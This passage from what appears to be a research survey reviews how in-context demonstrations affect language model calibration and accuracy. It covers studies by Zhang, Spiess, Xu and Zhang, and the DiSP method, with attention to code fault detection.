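| Common-sense questions | 0.36 / 0.048 | 0.59 / 0.232 | 0.64 / 0.283 | 0.65 / 0.289 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration first worsens and then improves as demonstrations are added, but of the three rows, only the film reviews show this pattern. On news topics, the first demonstration cut calibration error by more than four fifths. On common-sense questions, where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the error was still high at eight demonstrations.

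A higher ECE can reflect underconfidence as well as overconfidence. With one demonstration, the model was right on 93% of the film reviews, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of the ECE of 0.163. The rest must be underconfidence, which is far less dangerous in a fault detector. Some of this underconfidence may come from how the study measured confidence. On news topics without demonstrations, the average confidence was 0.214. If the four labels shared all of the probability, the most likely one would have at least 0.25, so the model must have given much of its probability to words that are not labels. A demonstration shows the model which words to use, which raises its confidence even if it has learned nothing about the task.

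The models were overconfident on the reasoning tasks. For example, when asked what a curious person who is blind and paralysed would do, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly chose "go somewhere" with a probability of 50%, and the 30-billion-parameter model chose the same answer with a probability of 97%.

Repeating a demonstration reduced accuracy and worsened calibration. With eight different film reviews as demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had an accuracy of 0.954 and an ECE of 0.064. When one review and its label were repeated eight times, accuracy fell to 0.820 and ECE rose to 0.111. A retriever that fills a prompt with near copies comes close to this extreme case.

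Spiess and colleagues did use retrieved demonstrations, for code completion. After the instruction-following version of GPT-3.5 had completed a line, a second prompt asked whether the completion was correct. They measured confidence as the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The demonstrations were five earlier completions, each with the correct verdict. The last column gives the skill score after rescaling, which fits a curve from the model's confidence to known outcomes.

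| Demonstrations | ECE | Skill score | Skill score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Five random | 0.21 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Five chosen by BM25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Random demonstrations made the confidences worse and similar ones made them better. A skill score of 0.15 is respectable for a forecast, since the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good one. Rescaling raised the scores in the first two rows only to 0.00, which is no better than giving every answer the same confidence, so those confidences contained almost no usable information about which lines were right.

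These demonstrations helped GPT-3.5 to judge lines it had already written, so the result does not show that similar demonstrations make a model's ordinary answers better calibrated. The model may also have learned little about the code from them. The pool came from the same 50 projects as the queries, so the neighbours were probably often from the same project as the query, and the model's success rate on that project may have been unusually high or low. Averaging the five neighbours' verdicts without a language model would show how much of the gain comes from these differences in success rate, but the published comparison did not include this baseline.

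We found no test of calibration for demonstrations chosen by combined semantic, lexical and syntactic similarity, although one may exist. The results for SCCLLM, GRACE and SVA-ICL cover the wording of comments, F1 and accuracy. Spiess and colleagues chose demonstrations by word overlap alone, and Zhang and colleagues did not choose them by similarity. Neither group checked whether a model is less confident when its closest demonstration has the wrong label for the query. The weighted-vote theory gives reason for concern because it put about 98% of the vote on the wrong answer in the bounds-check example.

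### Choosing demonstrations the model gets wrong

Confidence can also guide the choice of demonstrations. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, look for examples on which the model is confidently wrong. They define the misconfidence of an example with input $x$ and correct label $y$ as

$$\psi=\frac{\max_{y'\neq y}p(y'\mid x,D)}{p(y\mid x,D)}$$

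If the model assigns a faulty function a 90% probability of being safe and a 10% probability of being faulty, $\psi$ is 9. If the probabilities are reversed, $\psi$ is 0.11. In-Context Reflection starts with 16 random demonstrations, uses them to compute $\psi$ for a pool of 500 examples, and replaces eight of the 16 with the examples that have the highest $\psi$. It then uses the resulting prompt for every query.

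This method averaged 80.0% accuracy with GPT-3.5 on 13 tasks, mostly hate speech, sentiment and sentence comparison. Random demonstrations averaged 71.2%, nearest neighbours 74.5%, and the best competing method 76.0%. Several of the test sets have only 70 to 110 queries, so the results for single tasks are less certain than the average.

Replacing only half of the prompt was important. When Xu and Zhang chose all 16 demonstrations by misconfidence, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the tasks with balanced labels and by 5 to 12 points on the others. They attribute the drop to losing the normal mix of labels, the same problem that made Learn-from-Mistakes drift towards "vulnerable".

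Label balance may also explain part of the gain. On a paraphrase recognition task, most of the model's confident mistakes were on pairs labelled "yes". In-Context Reflection added such pairs to the prompt, and the model then did much better on "yes" cases. Adding random "yes" pairs might have had a similar effect, and testing this would show whether it matters that the model had got the added pairs wrong. Mislabelled examples in the pool are another risk, because a correct, confident answer to one has a very high misconfidence. In a collection such as Big-Vul, the method could therefore tend to select the mislabelled examples.

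### Predicting whether a prompt will work

Wang, Yang and colleagues present DiSP in *Easier to Judge than to Find* (May 2026). DiSP draws sets of demonstrations at random and predicts whether the language model will answer correctly with each set, instead of searching for the best demonstrations.

1. For each training query, the language model answers with 20 random sets, each containing one demonstration per label. The share of correct answers places the query in one of four levels of difficulty.
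2. A small classifier, the router, learns to predict the level from the query alone. For each of the three easier levels, another classifier, the judge, learns to predict whether a given query and set will succeed.
3. For a new query, DiSP draws up to 10, 20 or 30 sets, depending on the predicted level, and uses the first one that the judge accepts.
4. If the router predicts the hardest level, or the judge rejects every set, DiSP uses a random set and flags the query as risky.

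If a share $\rho$ of random sets would succeed, the chance that $K$ draws include at least one successful set is $1-(1-\rho)^K$. For $\rho=0.1$ and 30 draws, the chance is 96%, but the judge still has to identify a successful set.

Wang and colleagues tested DiSP on five data sets: one of question types, one of news topics, two of film reviews, and one that tests whether a sentence follows from another. Uprise, Se² and SeDPO are trained selectors from 2023 to 2025.

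| Selection | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Random | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| SeDPO | 71.5% | 78.4% |
| Se² | 72.1% | 80.1% |
| Uprise | 73.6% | 80.3% |
| BM25 | 74.8% | 80.5% |
| DiSP | 77.6% | 82.9% |

The paper highlights an improvement of up to 3.4% over learned selectors and a speed-up of up to 23 times. The first figure matches the 3.4-point gap on question types. BM25 was the strongest competitor on average, and DiSP beat it by 2.8 and 2.4 points. The published percentages suggest about 150 test queries per data set, so each lead amounts to roughly 20 answers out of 750. The 23-fold speed-up is relative to SeDPO, which took 157.6 minutes in total against DiSP's 6.8, and almost all of the difference is training time. DiSP was twice as fast as Uprise. The timings leave out BM25, which needs no training.

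DiSP's flags come closest to identifying the answers a user should not trust. DiSP flagged 2.2% of queries, and 88.3% of those belonged to the hardest level, where fewer than one in ten random demonstration sets succeed. But about 17% of all queries were in that level, so if the data sets are of similar size, DiSP flagged only about 12% of the hardest queries. A flag is a good reason to send a query to a person or a stronger model, but the lack of a flag is little evidence that an answer is reliable.

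On near-identical code, such a judge would have the same circular problem that Test Task Fine-tuning has in fault detection. If the language model gives a vulnerable function and its patched version the same label, the judge can identify the correct label only if it can already distinguish the vulnerable function from the patched one.
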